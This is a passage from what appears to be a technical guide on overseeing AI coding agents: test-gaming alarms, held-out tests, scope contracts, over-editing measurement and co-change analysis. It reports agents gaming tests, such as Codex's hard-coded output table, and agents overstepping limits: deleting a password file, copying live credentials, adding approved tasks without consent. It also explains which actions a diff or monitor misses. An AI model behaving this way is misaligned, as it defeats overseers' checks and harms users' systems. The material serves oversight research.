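Pull requests change tests more often than single commits do. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) compared 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects, including 18,375 with signs of agent involvement. They estimated that, for pull requests of the same size in a typical project, 55.0% of those with agents changed tests, against 45.8% of those without. The unadjusted rates were both about 60%, which hid the difference because the agents' pull requests came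 mostly from projects that test less.

The agents also changed tests in different ways than humans did. Among pull requests that touched tests, the share that added a test was about 7 to 10 percentage points higher for agents than for humans. The share that modified an existing test was 5 to 8 points lower, and the share that deleted one was 1 to 4 points lower. About 4% to 5% of the agents' pull requests deleted a test, depending on the context. Agents and humans differed least in how often they deleted tests tied to code changed in the same pull request. Milanese and colleagues suggest that agents delete tests mainly when the change requires it, for instance because the function being tested no longer exists.

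Weakened assertions are harder to count. In a typical project, agents removed or rewrote at least one assertion in about 14% of their changes to existing tests, the same rate as humans. A modified test lost all its checks in 0.79% of the agents' cases and 0.49% of the humans'. Most of these cases came from a few projects, and in some the developer may have only moved the checks into a shared function. The researchers therefore draw no conclusion about who weakens tests more often.

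### Which alarms are worth keeping

Suppose 1% of changes are gamed and every gamed change edits a test file. The second assumption makes the alarm look better than it is, as Ghosh's results show. Out of 1,000 changes, 10 are gamed and 990 are honest. If 23% of the honest changes also edit tests, the alarm flags all 10 gamed changes and about 228 honest ones, so only about 4% of the flagged changes are gamed.

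Honest test edits can be even more common. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) found that 81.5% of successful agent patches on a version of SWE-bench edited a test file. At that rate, the alarm flags about 807 honest changes, and only about 1% of its flags are correct, which is hardly better than picking changes at random.

The same calculation for some narrower alarms gives:

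| Alarm | Gamed changes flagged, out of 10 | Honest changes flagged, out of 990 | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any test edit, if 23% of honest changes edit tests | 10 | 228 | 4% |
| Any test edit, if 81.5% do | 10 | 807 | 1% |
| Deleted test, if 5% of honest changes delete one | At most 10 | 50 | At most 17% |
| Test value in the new code | 4 or 5 | 0 to 15 | 24% or more |
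| AI judge with the session record | 10 | 25 | 29% |

The last two rows use Ghosh's rates. The rule for test values had no false alarms in 202 honest solutions. A true rate of up to about 1.5% could produce that result by chance, so the table allows for as many as 15 false alarms. The rate could be higher in a large project, where tests and code share more constants.

The alarm for any test edit is not worth keeping, and neither is one for new tests. These are more useful:

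- An edit to a file that the maintainer told the agent not to change.
- A deleted or skipped test when the code it covers still exists.
- An existing test that has lost all its assertions.
- A distinctive value from the tests in the program's own code.
- A configuration change after which fewer tests run.

When the test files are protected, the overseer can also run the maintainer's original copies, as Zhong and colleagues did in one experiment. The agent's edits to the tests then don't affect the result, though they still show that it ignored an instruction. Running the original tests does not catch special cases in the program itself.

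Rewritten assertions are too common to trigger an alarm on their own, so an AI judge should review them. New tests need a different check because an agent can write a test that passes no matter what the code does. An overseer can catch many of these by running the new tests on the parent commit, where a test for the bug being fixed should fail.

### What held-out tests add

A held-out test can reveal bad code that looks normal in the diff. In EvilGenie, 14 solutions passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Human reviewers classed seven as gaming and three as heuristics, meaning shortcuts that worked on many inputs without solving the whole problem. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every held-out test, but no hard-coded solution did when the problem's tests were sound.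 Held-out tests are therefore an easy first filter to run before a judge reads the code.

They matter more as tasks get longer. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and the held-out tests combined features that the task description already required. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a held-out test did both in a single query. The researchers measured the gap between the two pass rates:

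gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

All the agents scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but the gap widened with program size. At the 90th percentile, where the worst tenth of runs begins, it grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some small tasks had large gaps and some large ones did not. The agents ran on models such as GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. Stronger models in the study had smaller gaps, but none eliminated them.

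One of the largest gaps between visible and held-out test scores came from an obvious cheat. Asked to write a C compiler, Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. An earlier attempt in the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search program managing the agent selected the table for its higher visible score. A reviewer who opened the diff would have recognised the table quickly.

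One failure on the database task was much harder to see. An agent wrote separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. Each part worked by itself, but the parts did not share information about the columns, so a query that combined them failed. The solution passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Its diff contained no copied answers or special cases, and a reviewer would have had to trace a query through several parts of a large program to find the fault. Zhao and colleagues found that failures like this were far more common than deliberate cheating.

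Making the visible tests more thorough did not reliably solve the problem. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler task grew by 25 points. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding every test nearly eliminated gaming on their impossible tasks but also made agents worse at the original, solvable ones. A maintainer can leave the ordinary tests visible and keep a second set out of the repository and its history. If the agent sees which of those tests failed, it can fit its code to them, and the maintainer will need new ones.

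## Checking whether a change stays within the task

An agent can solve a task honestly and still change things nobody asked it to change. In the parser example, the leap-year fix was correct, but the same pull request kept every user logged in for a day. The tests still passed because none covered session length. An overseer needs to know what the task allowed before deciding whether an edit like this is out of scope.

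### Writing down the scope

Most requests leave their limits unstated. "Fix the leap-year bug" gives no hint of whether the agent may tidy the surrounding code, change what `parse_date` returns or install a package. A written scope should cover the files the agent may edit, the interfaces it must preserve, and the side effects it may cause outside the repository. For the parser, it might look like this:

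```yaml
task: parse_date must accept 29 February in leap years
may_edit: [dates.py, tests/test_dates.py, docs/dates.md]
must_edit: [dates.py]
read_only: [calendar_page.py]
must_not_edit: [settings.py, .github/]
interface: parse_date keeps its arguments and return type
side_effects: may run the tests; no network, installs or deletions
```

The file categories come from Eun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance*. They gave a Codex-based agent 40 maintenance tasks from a company's code, once with only the request and once with a "boundary contract" that sorted files into these categories. A separate agent drafted the contracts from prepared notes on the project. With a contract, edits outside the expected set fell from 56 to 22, expected edits that the agent left out fell from 62 to 34, and fully acceptable patches rose from 9 to 18.

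The contract probably produced part of that improvement by showing the agent where to look rather than by restraining it. The agent still made 22 extra edits with the contract, so an overseer has to check the result. This was a pilot in one project, with one run per task in each condition.

A written scope helps the reviewer too. *Software Delegation Contracts* (Schmalbach, 2026) compared ordinary requests with contracts that listed allowed paths, allowed commands and forbidden actions. With contracts, the share of agents' reports that listed the changed files with reasons rose from 7% to 93%. The contracts could not reduce scope violations, because no agent touched a file outside the expected set in any of the 64 runs, with or without a contract. The ten tasks were small and the program had only 600 lines, so agents had little opportunity to change unrelated files.

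The scope can also be wrong. An agent may discover that the bug is in a file it was told not to edit, and Eun and colleagues leave open whether it should obey, object or revise the contract. From an overseer's point of view, the agent should stop and ask. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) shows what can happen otherwise. The researchers asked for some changes to be redone, and the coordinating agent took their reply as consent to add four tasks to the approved task file during the run. Elsewhere in the project, they approved deleting one batch of files, and the agent then deleted similar files in two rounds without asking. The overseer should therefore keep the scope file where the agent cannot edit it, and approval for one action should not carry over to the next.

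### Comparing changed files with an allowed list

The quickest check compares the names of the changed files with the written scope. This command lists every file that differs between the agent's branch and the point where it left the main branch:

```
git diff --name-only --no-renames main...agent-branch
```

The `--no-renames` option makes a moved file appear under both its old and new names, so an agent can't move a file out of a protected folder unnoticed. A short program then flags any name that matches a forbidden pattern or matches none of the allowed ones. *ANCHOR* (2026), which tests how well coding agents follow constraints, uses path rules like these.

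ANCHOR also has rules that search the text of a diff. According to its instructions, Git shows a modified line as one line removed and another added, so a word that the edit left in place appears in both. A rule against new uses of that word therefore has to compare the added lines with the removed ones.

A path check takes little compute, gives the same answer every time, and would have flagged `settings.py`. But it can't detect an unwanted edit inside an allowed file, and it raises a false alarm whenever the fix needs a file that the maintainer didn't think to allow. Its detection rate is also unknown. Schmalbach's path check raised no alarms in 64 runs, but those runs contained no violations.

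### Removing each edit to see whether it was needed

A more thorough approach is to take each edit out and see whether anything breaks. Goel and colleagues turned this into a method called Delta Residue Attribution, which works as follows:

1. Replay the agent's edits on the original files, recording which step last wrote or deleted each line.
2. Split the final patch into units. A unit is a block of neighbouring changed lines in one file, and a new or deleted file counts as one unit.
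3. Trace each unit to the latest step that wrote or deleted any of its lines, and label that step by its purpose, such as debugging or fixing.
4. Revert one unit and leave the rest of the patch in place.
5. Rerun the task's tests. If they fail, the unit is needed. If they pass, it is unneeded. Then restore the unit and try the next one.

Write *n*(*u*) = 1 if unit *u* is needed and 0 if it is not. For a patch with *k* units, the necessity precision (NP) is the share that are needed:

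NP = (*n*(*u*₁) + *n*(*u*₂) + … + *n*(*u*ₖ)) / *k*

Suppose the agent's patch for the leap-year bug has five separate units:

| Unit | Edit | On the allowed list? | Tests without it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `dates.py`: import Python's `calendar` module | Yes | Fail | Needed |
| 2 | `dates.py`: add the leap-year rule | Yes | Fail | Needed |
| 3 | `dates.py`: return `None` if the input is not text | Yes | Pass | Unneeded |
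| 4 | `dates.py`: print the input, left over from debugging | Yes | Pass | Unneeded |
| 5 | `settings.py`: lengthen the login session | No | Pass | Unneeded |

Two of the five units are needed, so NP = 2/5 = 0.4. The path check flags only unit 5. The removal test also flags units 3 and 4, but it does not distinguish a stray print statement from a security change.

Reverting units one at a time can also mislead. If the agent had added a logging call and the import it depends on elsewhere in the file, reverting the import alone would break the code. The import would count as needed even though the agent could have left out both.

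The removal test also fails to detect a gamed patch. If the agent had hard-coded 29 February 2024, removing that special case would make the visible test fail, so the method would count the special case as needed.

### How much agents over-edit

Goel and colleagues applied the method to 7,660 successful trajectories from 18 models, all running in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. Most came from SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of SWE-bench. The other 932 came from DeepSWE, which has longer tasks in five languages.

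On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer who originally fixed the issue. Most of the difference was in tests, since the ratio was 1.09 outside test files and 0.86 for code alone. The benchmark restores its own test files before grading, so it can't show whether an agent's tests were needed, and every test edit is counted as extra. By that count, 61% of the extra edits were to tests, 21% to code, 13% to documentation, and 5% to comments and formatting. Since most patches edit a test file, an overseer should not treat test edits as scope violations by default.

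On average, 11% of the code units in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with 14% in a developer's. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than developers, and three, all versions of Google's Gemini Flash, left significantly more. On DeepSWE, the averages were about 20% for agents and 21% for developers. Code made up 58% of the extra edits on DeepSWE, and models that solved more tasks there tended to leave more unneeded code.

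The 11% figure understates the problem for larger patches because it is an average over patches, and many have only one code unit, which the method automatically counts as needed. Across all code units on SWE-bench Verified, about 26% were unneeded. In patches with at least two code units, the average was about 25% for agents and 27% for developers, so agents still compare well with people. But a reviewer of a multi-part change should expect about a quarter of its code to be unnecessary for the tests.

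Only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded code units came from debugging steps, while 83% came from steps in which the agent was writing the fix. A tool that deletes leftover print statements would therefore remove very little of the unneeded code.

### How the verdict depends on the tests

In this method, "unneeded" means only that the tests pass without the edit. Tests often miss behaviour that the developer wanted, so Goel and colleagues had a language model write small programs, called probes, that ran the affected code with and without each unneeded unit. The behaviour changed for 89% of the agents' units, so a reviewer can't assume that they are harmless.

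The researchers also ran the probes on the developer's version:

- For 36% of the unneeded units, the developer's fix behaved like the agent's full patch. The edit was probably right, and the tests had missed it.
- For 45%, the developer's fix behaved like the patch without the unit, so the agent had added behaviour that the developer had not.
- For 8%, the results were mixed or matched neither version.
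- For 11%, no probe found any difference.

Only the second group is good evidence that the agent did more than the task required.

The same problem affects developers' own patches. With the task tests alone, an average of 14% of the code units in a developer's patch were judged unneeded, and adding the probes cut this to 3%. Pooling the units from all patches gives 33% for the task tests alone, which isn't comparable with the 3% because that figure is an average over patches.

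The choice of standard even decides whether agents or developers come out ahead:

| A code unit counts as needed if | Unneeded, agents | Unneeded, developers |
|---|---|---|
| The task tests fail without it | 11% | 14% |
| The tests fail, or it matches the developer's behaviour | 7.5% | 3% |
| The tests fail, or any behaviour changes | 2.2% | 3% |

The middle row favours developers because their patches automatically match their own behaviour, whereas a reasonable alternative design would count against the agent. The fairest reading is that agents and developers are about equally economical with code on these tasks.

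### Pruning compared with an AI judge

An overseer rarely has the benchmark's hidden tests, but can run the removal test with the project's existing tests and those the agent wrote. Goel and colleagues tried this as automatic pruning, in which a program permanently deleted any unit if those tests still passed without it.

They compared pruning with a self-audit, in which a language model saw the issue and the finished diff, and had to justify each edit or drop it. The auditor was usually the model that had written the patch, and otherwise a close relative. The self-audit is also the best available measurement of how well an AI judge can assess scope from a task and a diff. The results below use the middle standard from the previous table:

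| | Pruning | Self-audit |
|---|---|---|
| Patches covered | 2,495 | 6,345 |
| Share of unneeded code found | 67.3% | 35.5% |
| Share of removed code that was unneeded | 46.3% | 65.7% |
| Patches that still worked afterwards | 89.1% | 98.2% |

Pruning found nearly twice as much of the unneeded code as the other method, but more than half of what it removed was needed, and it broke about one working patch in nine. Most of the mistaken removals affected behaviour that neither set of tests covered. Pruning also worked on little more than a third of the patches, mainly because the trajectories for the rest had no test command that could be run separately. The two methods covered different patches, so the comparison is approximate.

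The self-audit dropped only about 4% of the needed code units, so the units it flags are worth checking. But it missed nearly two-thirds of the unneeded ones, so an audit that flags nothing is weak evidence that a change is in scope. A judge from a different model family might do better, since it would not be reviewing its own choices.

Neither method is good enough to delete code unsupervised. An overseer can instead use both to produce questions for the reviewer, such as "why does this patch now return `None` for bad input?" The overseer should start with the project's existing tests, because an agent could protect an unwanted edit by writing a test for it. For example, a new test that requires sessions to last a day would make the change to `settings.py` look needed.

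A judge also needs to see the written scope. Schmalbach had AI reviewers rate each change without seeing the contract, the written scope that some of the agents had worked under. Agents with a contract scored slightly lower on scope than agents without one (4.87 out of 5, against 5.00), although every agent had stayed within its allowed files. The contracts had prompted more thorough tests, which some reviewers mistook for overreach. The difference comes from only four pairs of runs, but an easy remedy is to state in the scope whether extra tests are welcome and show it to the judge.

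### When a reviewer makes the change larger

AI reviewers can also push an agent beyond its task, as happened in one failure in *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026). *Adversarial Review* paired a coding agent with a reviewer and added a critic to challenge the reviewer's comments. This raised the share of issues solved on SWE-bench Verified from 71.6% to 75.2%.

The issue was a request for a `header_rows` option when writing tables in RST, a text format, with the astronomy library Astropy. Working alone, the agent solved it with a 24-line patch. In the version with reviewers, the reviewer asked during planning, "what if the user calls read() separately?" The critic did not object that this was outside the issue. The agent then added a new `read()` method and removed an existing setting, `start_line=3`. The patch grew to 32 lines and failed the hidden tests.

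Qiu and Gill treat both extra edits as scope creep. That judgment is questionable because the fix that Astropy's maintainers merged also removed `start_line=3` and added a `read()` method. The reviewer may have raised a fair point that the agent handled badly. Either way, the agent extended its task in response to a question, without checking with the person who had set the task. Qiu and Gill suggest adding a critic that checks scope. A simpler rule would be to send the maintainer any suggestion that goes beyond the written scope.

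### Unneeded edits and unauthorized ones

Whether the tests need an edit and whether the task permits it are separate questions:

| | Permitted | Not permitted |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests need it** | The leap-year rule | A fix to a shared date library that the scope protects |
| **Tests do not need it** | A new page of documentation | The longer login session |

The documentation would fail the removal test even if the maintainer had explicitly asked for it. The edit to the shared library would pass, although another team may depend on the old behaviour. The removal test is therefore only part of the evidence, and the overseer also has to check the request and the written scope. The agent's description of its own change can't replace these checks, because it may leave out the library edit.

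The size of an edit is a poor guide to how much it matters. Making sessions last longer can take one line, while a new documentation page may take hundreds. An overseer with limited time should first review edits that break the written scope, then unneeded edits that change behaviour, and finally unneeded edits that don't.

### Unauthorized actions on ordinary tasks

The over-editing study covers only what ended up in a patch. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers everything an agent did during a task. It calls an action overeager if the request does not authorize it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads data marked as sensitive. The paper's benchmark generator, OverEager-Gen, sets harmless tasks in folders that contain something the agent should leave alone. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk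 files and `.env.old`, the only copy of some production passwords. Three of the four agents shown in the paper deleted `.env.old`.

Researchers tested how much it matters to state the limits of a task. They wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except that one included a passage setting out what the user consented to. Claude Code, running the Chinese model GLM-4.6, never overstepped when the passage was included, but did so in 17.1% of scenarios without it. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, removing the passage raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8%.

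This supports writing the scope down, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. In a larger set of 500 scenarios, which also varied the wording and the files, the gap between no stated limit and an explicit one was only 2.6 percentage points for the same agent and model, too small to distinguish from chance. The first set was hand-picked and probably more sensitive to the wording. The result also suggests that safety tests that spell out the limits may reveal little about how the agent behaves when a user doesn't.

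A follow-up study, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found higher rates. It ran four agents with five models each on 10,000 harmless tasks and recorded overeager behaviour in 19.51%. Rates ranged from 4.80% for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.20% for the open-source agent OpenHands with GLM-5.

SNARE calls these figures elicitation rates because they do not estimate how often agents overstep in normal use. It devotes part of its testing to the kinds of scenario that have already caused trouble, and adds pressure such as a demo due in five minutes. It also counts any run that adds or deletes a file, including changes the user would have accepted.

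The file rule probably also affects the comparison between agents. In SNARE, the choice of agent explained 56% of the variation and the choice of model 21%, and OpenHands was the worst by far. OpenHands was the best in the earlier benchmark, which had no such rule. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it went from 1.1% there to 42.8% in SNARE. Neither ranking is a good basis for choosing an agent, especially as newer models have replaced most of those tested.

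### Which of these actions a diff would show

A diff shows a change only if the agent commits it to a file that Git tracks. Many of the actions in the two benchmarks would leave no trace there:

| Action | Would it appear in the diff? |
|---|---|
| Removing a login check or a licence notice from the code | Yes |
| Changing a production setting | Yes, if Git tracks the settings file |
| Copying a live password into a script | The copy would, but not the reading of the original |
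| Deleting `.env.old` | Often not, because many projects tell Git to ignore such files |
| Installing a package | Only if the agent also changes a tracked dependency file |
| Adding a startup command to the user's `.bashrc` | No, because the file is normally outside the repository |
| Force pushing, or commenting on a pull request | No, but the hosting service may have a record |
| Reading a private key, uploading data or clearing a database table | No |

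In SNARE's password case, the agents were supposed to move a database to a new format and refer to the password through a variable. Instead, they opened a configuration file and wrote the live connection details into `migration.sql`. A reviewer could spot those details in the diff and infer that the agent had read the file. If the agent had read the file but copied nothing from it, the diff would look normal.

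OverEager-Gen's list of possible actions roughly indicates how much a diff can miss. Only nine of the 55 actions write to files directly, and Git doesn't record all of those, since it ignores changes of file ownership and empty folders. The rest include reading credentials, contacting other computers and sending messages. Neither study reports what share of the overeager runs a diff would have revealed. To catch actions that a diff misses, an overseer needs the session log, or restrictions that stop the agent from taking them.

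### Showing people the shape of a change

A reviewer reading a large diff file by file can easily miss that the agent has changed an unrelated part of the system. *Rasoi* (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that draws a project as a map of connected components and highlights what an agent added, modified or removed. The reviewer can start with the whole system and zoom in on a part that looks wrong.

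Twelve developers used Rasoi on their own projects for a week. One confirmed that an agent had changed only the command-handling code, as expected. Another had asked an agent to make an app "more robust" and noticed a "-1" in the map's legend. The agent had removed a sound that warned users of problems. A third had asked an agent to split a program into modules. The map showed no new components, so the developer became suspicious before running the code, which turned out to be broken.

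Ten of the 12 developers said the tool made them more confident that they understood the code, while only two said it increased their trust in the agent. That is a good sign for oversight, but the study did not show whether their confidence was justified, because it had no comparison group and did not measure how many unwanted changes they missed. The maps also leave out detail to stay readable, so a one-line change to the login session might appear only as a modified settings component. A reviewer would still have to open the diff to see what changed.

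## Using past co-changes to find unexpected or missing files

A written scope only works if the maintainer can predict which files a task will need. An overseer can also use co-changes in the project's history to judge whether a pull request has left out a file or includes one that doesn't belong.

### Counting files that change together

A co-change graph is a network whose nodes are files and whose links show how often two files changed together. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, define such a graph for Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics. The weight of each link is the number of merged pull requests that modified both files. An overseer can also count commits:

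```
git log --full-history --no-merges --format=%H main -- dates.py | sort > parser.txt
git log --full-history --no-merges --format=%H main -- tests/test_dates.py | sort > tests.txt
comm -12 parser.txt tests.txt | wc -l
```

The first two commands list the commits that changed each file, and the third counts the commits that appear in both lists. The lists omit commits made before a file was renamed, so a recently renamed file will seem to have almost no history.

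Suppose the project has 1,000 commits. The parser changed in 40 of them, its test file in 50, and both together in 30. Three measures describe the link:

- Support is the number of commits that changed both files, here 30. Some researchers divide by the total, which gives 3%.
- Confidence is the share of commits changing one file that also changed the other. From parser to test it is 30/40 = 0.75, and from test to parser it is 30/50 = 0.6.
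- Lift is the confidence divided by how often the second file changes in general. The test file changes in 5% of all commits, so the lift is 0.75/0.05 = 15. Two unrelated files should have a lift of about 1.

With *n* for a number of commits and *N* for the total:

confidence(A → B) = *n*(A and B) / *n*(A)

lift(A, B) = *N* × *n*(A and B) / (*n*(A) × *n*(B))

Confidence can be misleading because a file that changes very often will have high confidence with almost every other file. *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins* (Hereiz, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from plugins for Claude Code, which combine scripts and settings with written instructions for the agent. Pull requests that changed a plugin's agent definitions also changed its "skills" (instructions for particular kinds of task) 56.6% of the time, but the lift was only 0.78 because about 73% of all the pull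 requests changed skills. The selection of the data may partly explain the low lift, since every pull request had to touch some part of a plugin, and one that left the skills alone had to change something else.

High lift doesn't prove that two changes are connected either. Within skills, Python scripts and their supporting text files changed together more often than expected by chance, with a lift of 1.58. Hereiz and colleagues then read 64 pull requests that modified both a script and an instruction file. In 78% of them, the script change was the reason for the text change, and in the other 22% the two changes were unrelated.

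### Tools that look for forgotten edits

The best-known tools in this field help programmers find edits they have forgotten. *Mining Version Histories to Guide Software Changes* (Zimmermann, Weißgerber and colleagues, 2005) describes an early one called ROSE. It finds every past change that included all the items the programmer has changed so far, then ranks the other items in those past changes by confidence. An item can be a file or something smaller, such as a function. ROSE warns only when support is at least 3 and confidence is at least 0.9, so it would not warn about the missing parser test, which has a confidence of 0.75.

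To test the warnings, the researchers took real changes from eight open-source projects and left out one item at a time. ROSE warned about only 3% of these incomplete changes, and about three-quarters of those warnings included the missing item. It also warned about 2% of complete changes. The researchers concluded that programmers should take the warnings seriously, but the two rates are very close. If 100 out of 1,000 changes lacked an item, ROSE would warn about 3 of those and 18 of the 900 complete ones, so only about one warning in seven would be justified. The paper's precision of 66% comes from a test in which every change had something missing.

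ROSE also finds nothing if the files in the current change have never all changed together. *Generalizing the Analysis of Evolutionary Coupling for Software Change Impact Analysis* (Rolfsnes, Di Alesio and colleagues, 2016) introduced TARMAQ to deal with this. If an agent has changed files *a*, *b* and *c*, and no past commit changed all three, TARMAQ uses the commits that changed two of them. If no commit changed two, it uses commits that changed one. It then ranks the other files in those commits by support, and uses confidence to break ties.

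Neither tool can suggest a file that has never changed with any file in the current change. *Detecting Evolutionary Coupling Using Transitive Association Rules* (Islam et al., 2018) describes a method that can, by following chains of co-changes. If *a* has changed with *b*, and *b* with *c*, the method can suggest *c* when a programmer changes *a*.

Kitabayashi and Kobayashi (2026), in *GitCF*, look for similar past commits instead of exact matches. GitCF makes two rankings:

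1. It compares the set of files in the current change with the set in each past commit, giving less weight to files that change all the time. A file scores highly if many of the 120 most similar commits changed it.
2. It compares the words in the commit messages and the names that appear in the diffs, and scores files in the same way from the 30 most similar commits.

The final score weights the files at 30% and the words at 70%. In one case from the HBase database project, a developer upgraded the Thrift library but forgot to update a version rule in a second settings file. The main settings file changes with all sorts of files, so the chain method ranked the forgotten file seventh. GitCF ranked it second, probably because earlier commits about Thrift and version upgrades used the same words.

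The test set had 543 real omissions that developers in 17 projects had corrected in later commits. GitCF put a forgotten file in its top ten in 40.3% of cases, compared with 32.2% for the chain method and 14.7% for TARMAQ. GitCF's score may be a little high because Kitabayashi and Kobayashi chose its settings on the same 543 cases. The test set also contained no complete changes, which matters more for an overseer. GitCF ranks files even when none are missing, and nobody has measured how well its scores distinguish finished changes from unfinished ones.

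Tavakoli and Alimadadi (2026), in *Caprese*, combine history with evidence from running the program. Caprese works on individual functions in JavaScript applications. Its history mode looks for groups of functions that repeatedly change together, and calculates confidence as follows:

confidence(group) = *n*(whole group) / *n*(members that are in the current change)

Each *n* counts the commits that changed all of the functions named. The runtime mode runs the project's tests, records which functions call or share data with one another, and ranks functions by their distance from the change. A hybrid mode lists functions that both methods found first. For 100 changes in ten applications, two people worked out by hand which functions each change could affect. The table shows the average share of suggestions that were correct:

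| Suggestions considered | TARMAQ | History | Runtime | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 33% | 51% | 65% | 57% |
| Top 20 | 25% | 43% | 47% | 46% |
| Top 60 | 22% | 42% | 29% | 34% |

The two kinds of evidence overlap surprisingly little. On average, 77.4% of the correct functions in the hybrid mode's top 60 were found by only one of the two methods. The history scores are probably higher than they would be in real use, because Caprese could also learn from commits made after the change it was analysing. A correct suggestion means only that the change could affect the function, which may not need an edit.

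### Looking for unexpected files

The tools above take the files in a change and rank the files outside it. An overseer looking for scope violations would instead check whether each file inside the change is unexpected given the others.

A rule that flags every changed file the tool would not have suggested would flag most legitimate edits. When Zimmermann and colleagues gave ROSE one file from a real change, its suggestions included on average only 25% of the other files in that change, so the rule would have flagged about three-quarters of them. The figure is low partly because ROSE listed at most ten suggestions.

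A better test compares the number of joint changes with the number that chance would produce. Suppose the agent's pull request changes the parser and the authentication file, `auth.py`, but leaves out the parser's test. The authentication file has changed in 20 of the 1,000 commits, never with the parser:

| | Parser and its test | Parser and authentication |
|---|---|---|
| Commits changing the parser | 40 | 40 |
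| Commits changing the other file | 50 | 20 |
| Commits changing both | 30 | 0 |
| Joint changes expected by chance | 2 | 0.8 |
| Confidence, from the parser | 0.75 | 0 |
| Lift | 15 | 0 |

If the files were unrelated, the expected number of joint changes would be 40 × 20 / 1,000 = 0.8. The probability of seeing none is approximately:

P(no joint changes) ≈ e^(−*n*(A) × *n*(B) / *N*) = e^(−0.8) ≈ 0.45

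So chance alone would produce this result about 45% of the time, and the lift of zero is not good evidence that developers keep changes to these files separate. Even several years without a joint change can mean very little if both files rarely change.

The missing test is stronger evidence than the edit to the authentication file. The parser and its test changed together 30 times, compared with the two expected by chance, so the agent departed from a clear pattern. That doesn't prove there is a problem, since 10 of the 40 past parser changes also left out the test. The authentication edit is also unusual, but it would be just as unusual in any pull request, because the file changes in only 2% of commits. If the file is sensitive, the maintainer should protect it in the written scope instead of relying on co-change counts.

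With enough history, the never-seen pair would become the stronger sign. If *p*(A) and *p*(B) are the shares of commits that change each file, the number of commits needed for the probability of no joint changes to fall to 5% is:

*N* ≈ 3 / (*p*(A) × *p*(B))

For the parser and the authentication file, this is 3 / (0.04 × 0.02), or about 3,700 commits. By then the parser would have changed about 150 times, always without the authentication file and a quarter of the time without the test. An overseer who checks 20 pairs in one pull request should expect some odd results by chance. Dividing the 5% threshold by 20 to allow for this raises the requirement to about 7,500 commits.

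Past co-changes often provide stronger evidence of missing files than of unexpected ones, although missing files are usually the less serious problem. A missing test or documentation page usually means the work is unfinished, but it can also reveal a gamed fix, such as one that handles only one date. An unexpected file is a more direct sign that an agent has exceeded its authorized scope, but most projects have too little history to show that changing two particular files together is abnormal.

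### How the history can mislead

These methods have few past commits to learn from in a young repository. *What are the effects of history length and age on mining software change impact?* (Moonen, Rolfsnes and colleagues, 2018) tested ROSE, TARMAQ and a simpler method on 19 large systems. The scores imply that the methods could make a suggestion in only about 35% of cases after learning from 100 commits, and in about 61% after 2,000.

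Counts also become less useful as they age. When the history stopped 1,000 commits before the change, the methods' mean average precision, which is higher when the right files are near the top of the list, fell from 0.22 to 0.14. The overseer should therefore update the counts after every merge.

Bulk edits create false links between files. A commit that reformats 200 files records a joint change for each of the 19,900 pairs of those files. ROSE ignores changes to more than 30 items for this reason, while Moonen and colleagues set the limit at 300. *Practical guidelines for change recommendation using association rule mining* (2016) treats the maximum size of past changes as a setting that each project has to choose. The limit should apply only to the history used to find links, or an agent could avoid the check by making a very large change.

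The counts also assume that each commit has a single purpose, which Herzig (2013) identifies as a basic assumption of this kind of research. Tangled commits, which combine unrelated work, break that assumption. Squash merges can too, since they link every file that the branch changed. If a project switches to squash merging, its files will appear more closely linked. Counting by pull request throughout the project's history is more consistent, provided the hosting service still has the older pull requests.

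The agent's work also gradually becomes part of the history. Suppose maintainers merge five pull requests in which an agent changed both the parser and the authentication file. The pair's lift rises from zero to about 4.5, and a sixth such change looks normal. The overseer can keep a separate baseline from before the project adopted agents, but it will become outdated, and updating it with only human work is hard when agent commits are unmarked. A reasonable compromise is to calculate lift from both the old baseline and the full history, then examine any pair that looks normal only in the full history.

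### Using imports and written rules

When there is little version history, the code can show which files are related. For example, the import graph records which files load code from which others. *Evidence for a Functional Proximity Law in Multilayer Networks* (2026) found a correlation of 0.777 between imports and co-changes across the 20 most active top-level modules in Mathlib. But these modules are whole areas of mathematics, such as algebra and analysis, in a library of more than 7,500 files, so the result doesn't show that imports predict which individual files will change together.

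At a finer level, co-changes can match code dependencies poorly. Kitabayashi and Kobayashi cite a study of Apache projects in which 91% of the pairs linked by co-change had no direct dependency in the code. An overseer should therefore treat an import as a possible explanation for an unexpected pair, but should not find the lack of one suspicious.

A program can check every commit against written architectural rules without using version history. For example, a rule might say that the date parser must not import the authentication code. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, collected 184 such rules from instruction files that developers had written for coding agents, and checked 7,480 later commits against them. The program flagged 30 commits, and human review confirmed that 14 had broken a rule. These 14 made up 0.29% of commits with signs of agent involvement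 and 0.16% of the others.

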